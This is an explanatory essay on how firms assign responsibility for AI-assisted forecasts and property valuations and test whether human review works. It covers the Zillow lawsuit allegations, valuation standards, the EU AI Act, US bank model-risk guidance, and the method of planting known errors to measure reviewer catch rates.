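Investors who sued Zillow allege instead that managers overrode the model. *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion*, a 2024 court ruling, sets out their allegations. They say Zillow originally based its offers on an algorithm and input from specialist pricing analysts. It wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month but was falling behind its competitors, so it started Project Ketchup, a programme that added systematic "overlays" to its pricing. The investors' complaint, published by the law firm Kessler Topaz (2026),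 alleges that managers had decided the model was pricing homes too low to meet their volume targets, and that the overlays caused the company to overpay significantly.

If that account is accurate, it limits what the pricing analysts could have prevented. An analyst can lower the estimate for a house with a bad roof, but an overlay that raises all offers still applies to that house, and only the people who set the overlay can remove it.

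These are allegations, and the ruling let the investors sue as a group without deciding whether they were right. Hagens Berman (2024), a law firm for the investors, reported in November 2024 that the judge had put the case on hold during an appeal. The two accounts could both be true, since a model can forecast badly and managers can add to its errors. The record does not establish the popular version, in which an algorithm lost hundreds of millions of dollars by itself. If the investors are right, the case is more like the sales forecasts that staff raised because they wanted a bigger number.

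Another possible cause is that owners choose whether to accept an offer, and they know things about their homes that aren't in the model's data. This is general reasoning, not something Zillow has said. Suppose a model values half of all homes 5% too high and the rest 5% too low. If only owners whose offers are too high accept, the company overpays for every home it buys, even though the model has no bias on average. A reviewer who tested the model on all homes would approve it, and would need to test it on the homes whose owners accepted to find the problem.

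### What the rules ask of a valuer

Property valuers risk anchoring on an AVM's figure when it is already on the file. The closest classic evidence comes from a study that predates the everyday use of AVMs, Northcraft and Neale's *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987). Estate agents inspected a real house and received an information pack in which the asking price varied. Their valuations followed the asking price, though few of them listed it among the things they had considered. A valuer may have better reason to move towards the estimate of an AVM with a good record than towards an asking price. Still, a valuer who wants an independent opinion would do well to inspect the property and choose the comparable sales before seeing the AVM's figure.

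Many national professional bodies follow the International Valuation Standards. Under the edition that took effect on 31 January 2025, no model, including an automated valuation model (AVM), can produce a compliant valuation unless a valuer applies professional judgment. A valuer who copies an AVM's figure into a report therefore hasn't met the standard, even if the figure is accurate.

RICS, the professional body for surveyors, has a separate standard on the responsible use of AI, in force since 9 March 2026. Members must tell clients in writing when they intend to use AI for work that matters to the result, and must record whether they judge its output reliable. A later reviewer can examine this record as well as the signature, although a valuer can write "reviewed and considered reliable" without checking the output carefully.

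The US rule on automated valuation models (AVMs), in force since 1 October 2025, covers mortgage lenders and firms that package mortgages for investors when they use a model to value a borrower's main home. These companies must have controls that support a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect the data from manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest and comply with laws against discrimination. They must also test and review random samples. The rule doesn't cover a licensed appraiser who uses an AVM while preparing an appraisal, so in that case the check on the model depends on the appraiser's own work and professional standards.

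## Assigning responsibility and testing whether the review works

A signature on a valuation shows who is responsible for it, but the signer may have missed a mistake. A firm therefore has to assign responsibility for each AI-assisted number and also measure how often its reviewers catch errors.

### Naming someone who can change the number

Business leaders disagree about who is responsible when an AI-informed decision goes wrong. In a survey by the market research company GWI, described in ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, 34% of UK leaders said responsibility was shared. Another 23% named the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee who used the output. The danger of shared responsibility is that each person can assume somebody else checked the figure.

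A firm can divide the checking and still make one person responsible for the final number. For a revenue forecast, whoever maintains the AI system might be responsible for its known faults, an FP&A analyst for the evidence behind the growth rate, and the chief financial officer for the figure the board sees.

Each reviewer also needs the power to act on what they find. If the investors who sued Zillow are right, its pricing analysts couldn't remove the overlays that caused the overpayment, so holding the analysts responsible for it would have been unfair.

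### Whether the EU AI Act applies

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and Article 26 requires firms that use these systems to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

Most company forecasts and valuations fall outside the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, because Annex III doesn't list earnings forecasts, target prices or DCF valuations of businesses. The main financial uses it lists are credit checks on individuals and the risk assessment and pricing of life and health insurance. A home valuation is less clear-cut if it forms part of a system that decides whether someone can have a mortgage.

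Even for a listed use, the provider (the company that develops the system) can conclude that its system poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt. One ground is that the AI isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can lead people to follow an AI that is only meant to support them.

In its SCHUFA ruling on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice treated a decision as automated under data protection law if it rests decisively on a score, even when a person had the power to decide otherwise. That law protects personal data, so the ruling matters for a loan application but not for a forecast of a listed company's earnings.

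### Legislating against automation bias

The AI Act makes the provider responsible for enabling reviewers to stay aware of automation bias. But the firm that uses the system controls many causes of that bias, such as workload and training. A provider might put a warning in the manual and consider its duty done, while the firm gives one reviewer far too many outputs to check. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the firm should share the duty, and that a warning isn't enough because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

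Awareness is also a state of mind, which makes a breach hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses who examine the conditions of a review, for example by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. They suggest that testing a review process for automation bias by experiment could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would demand something so costly for every high-risk system.

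These are good reasons not to rely on a legal duty alone, but they don't show that human review is useless. A reviewer who is sometimes biased can still stop many errors, and can act on information the AI lacks, such as news from a sales manager about a customer. Requiring a named reviewer and records also gives investigators something to examine after a failure.

Laux and Ruschemeier also suggest that lawmakers may have named only automation bias in the Act because they would rather tolerate some human error than let power over decisions pass to AI. That argument could justify human review even where the AI is slightly more accurate, though it is much stronger for a decision about someone's loan than for a forecast of next month's fuel costs.

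### US guidance for banks

In April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get a model changed. Under the guidance, internal audit generally evaluates whether the bank's validation of its models is rigorous, and doesn't repeat the validation.

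The guidance covers neural networks that forecast earnings. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, generative AI and AI agents, so it doesn't apply to an LLM that drafts research or builds a discounted cash flow model. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

*Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued with the guidance, said the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI. The OCC, which supervises national banks, went further in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the US government's new term for AI. Under it, a bank's controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow. For example, the OCC (2026) says a simple rules-based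 agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. However, an internal draft can quickly become a higher-risk use if an analyst publishes its target price.

Examiners may consider whether reviewers have enough information, authority and practical ability to step in, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* also mentions records that allow a bank to reconstruct significant AI actions. The framework creates no new requirements, but US regulators have already asked banks whether people remain involved in key decisions and whether the banks can audit what their AI agents decide, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*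 (2026). Those questions concern agents in areas such as cybersecurity more than forecasts.

The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and according to a footnote, a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. The footnote doesn't name the reviewer or describe the checks. If a bank's only record of a valuation review were a note like that, the bank would struggle to show an examiner what the reviewer had done.

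### Published research and investment recommendations

A US rule called Regulation Analyst Certification requires analysts to certify that a research report accurately reflects their personal views. An analyst who reads an AI draft, finds it convincing and adopts its conclusion could truthfully sign this certification without opening any of the draft's sources. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, requires firms to supervise their staff under written procedures, but its general supervision rule doesn't prescribe how to check an AI draft.

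The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, sets a more demanding standard by requiring its members to have a reasonable and adequate basis for a recommendation, supported by appropriate research. In the institute's *AI in Finance* (2026), its head of research, Rhodri Preece, argues that the analyst keeps oversight and accountability when AI produces the work. He expects analysts to test assumptions and validate sources, which requires a good knowledge of finance.

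An analyst who can't explain why an AI draft assumes 4% growth would have trouble meeting that standard, even if growth turns out to be 4%. The standard doesn't specify how many sources the analyst has to open, so the firm has to decide.

### The author, a colleague or another AI

If the person who asked for the AI's output also checks it, no second reviewer is needed. That person knows what they asked for and may know the company well. But they have also read the AI's argument and may want to finish the task. Making their own estimate first doesn't fully protect them from the AI's influence, as the executives' Nvidia forecasts showed.

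A colleague is less attached to the draft than its author. Some indirect evidence supports involving other people, since the Nvidia forecasts improved after discussion with peers, and Xue and colleagues detected no loss of accuracy in large analyst teams. But a junior colleague may not challenge a senior author, much as the auditors leaned towards their partner's view of a business unit. A colleague may also check less carefully if the file already shows the author's approval, so the firm could hide it until the colleague has recorded a verdict.

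In the GWI survey, 36% of UK business leaders cross-checked AI output with a different AI tool, while 29% verified it most of the time and 31% only occasionally. These figures add up to 96%, so they may be alternative answers to one question. If so, some of the 36% may be using a second AI instead of checking the output themselves. ITPro doesn't give the sample size, and the survey wasn't limited to finance. GWI sells survey data, so it benefits from doubts about AI-generated insights.

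Two models can make the same error because they were trained on much of the same text. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, both extrapolated from past market returns. Two models can also use the same incorrect web page or lack the same local news. If the second model is given the first one's draft, it may accept the draft's framing and check only the details. The Federal Reserve guidance says that several bank models can similarly go wrong together if they share data, assumptions or methods.

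Suppose ten outputs each contain an error, and two reviewers, whether people or AIs, each catch six. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer catches on average 60% of the four errors the first missed, leaving 1.6. But suppose six of the errors are figures that don't match the filing and four are missing warnings about customers. If both reviewers catch only the wrong figures, all four missing warnings remain and the second review has added nothing.

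A second AI is more useful when it checks the draft against the original documents, as in Lee and colleagues' more careful summaries. But false alarms take up people's time. If 10 of 200 outputs contain errors, and an AI checker flags six of those along with 10% of the 190 sound outputs, a person has to review 25 flags, 19 of which are false alarms.

None of these studies compared all three arrangements on the same outputs, so the choice between them is partly guesswork. A firm could reasonably use software to check arithmetic and match figures to filings, and save a colleague's time for assumptions and missing information. It can then test whether that division works.

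### Planting known errors

A firm can measure how often reviewers catch errors by putting outputs with known errors into the normal queue. Suppose a reviewer receives 200 AI outputs a month and 5% of them, or ten, are materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to affect a decision. A reviewer who catches 60% of these stops six and misses four.

The 60% catch rate is an estimate. If reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. With ten real errors a month, about two to six could be getting through on average. Planting more errors would narrow the range.

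| Planted errors caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Real errors getting through each month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 36% to 81% | 1.9 to 6.4 |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% | 3.0 to 5.0 |
| 240 of 400 | 55% to 65% | 3.5 to 4.5 |

A test with 20 errors can show that a review catches almost nothing, but it can't reliably detect a modest improvement. If the reviewer catches 12 of 20 errors before training and 15 of another 20 afterward, the increase from 60% to 75% could easily be due to chance. The 5% error rate is also uncertain. If it came from five errors found in a thorough check of 100 outputs, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%.

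The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A misplaced decimal point is easier to spot than a growth rate that someone has raised without adding the investment needed to achieve it. The firm should report results by type of error. A reviewer who catches all ten wrong figures but only two of ten missing warnings scores 12 out of 20, and that total doesn't show that the reviewer needs help with omissions.

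Planting 20 errors in one month would raise the share of wrong outputs from 5% to about 14%, and a reviewer who keeps finding errors may start to look harder than usual. Planting two a month avoids this, but the test then takes ten months. Reviewers should know that the firm plants errors, but not which outputs it has altered. Someone outside the team should keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before anyone uses the output.

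The test should also measure how often reviewers introduce errors into sound outputs. In the example, 190 of the 200 outputs are sound. If the reviewer replaces 3% of those with wrong figures, that creates about six new errors, as many as the review removed.

### What existing studies imply about catch rates

Most of the finance studies measured outcomes such as forecast accuracy or the size of auditors' corrections, which don't show what share of AI errors a firm's reviewers catch.

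By a rough estimate, the 27 German bankers who judged loans with an AI's help corrected a little under half of its errors and overturned almost a quarter of its correct recommendations. This estimate assumes the AI was wrong about 30% of the loans, as its later online version suggests.

FM magazine's figures for the car-parts retailer show a similar catch rate, with managers overriding about half of the model's wrong recommendations. But they also overrode about 47% of its correct ones, so they were only slightly more likely to override the model when it was wrong. The catch rate alone would have made this review look moderately useful.

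### Using records from ordinary work

Planted errors test whether reviewers notice mistakes, but not whether their changes make real forecasts more accurate. To measure that, a firm has to save the AI's original figure and the reviewed one, then compare both with the outcome. It should look separately at the forecasts that reviewers changed, because the improvement is easy to overlook in the overall average. If reviewers changed 20 out of 100 forecasts and cut the average error on those by 2.5 percentage points, the average error for all 100 would fall by only 0.5 points.

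A log of overrides can show which changes help. For each override, the reviewer records the AI's figure, the replacement, the reason and the evidence. After a few quarters, the firm might find that changes based on news from a customer reduced forecast error, while changes made because a figure "looked too high" increased it. In a survey by BSI, the British standards body, only 32% of business leaders said their organisation had a process for logging problems or inaccuracies with AI tools.

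The log should cover accepted outputs too, with a short note of what the reviewer checked, because software records alone don't show this.

Review times can show that someone approved work without checking it properly. A reviewer who approves 40 research drafts in 20 minutes spends an average of 30 seconds on each, which isn't enough to check even one source. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer was careful, because they may have left the file open while doing something else. If the firm sets a minimum time, some reviewers will probably leave files open just to meet it.
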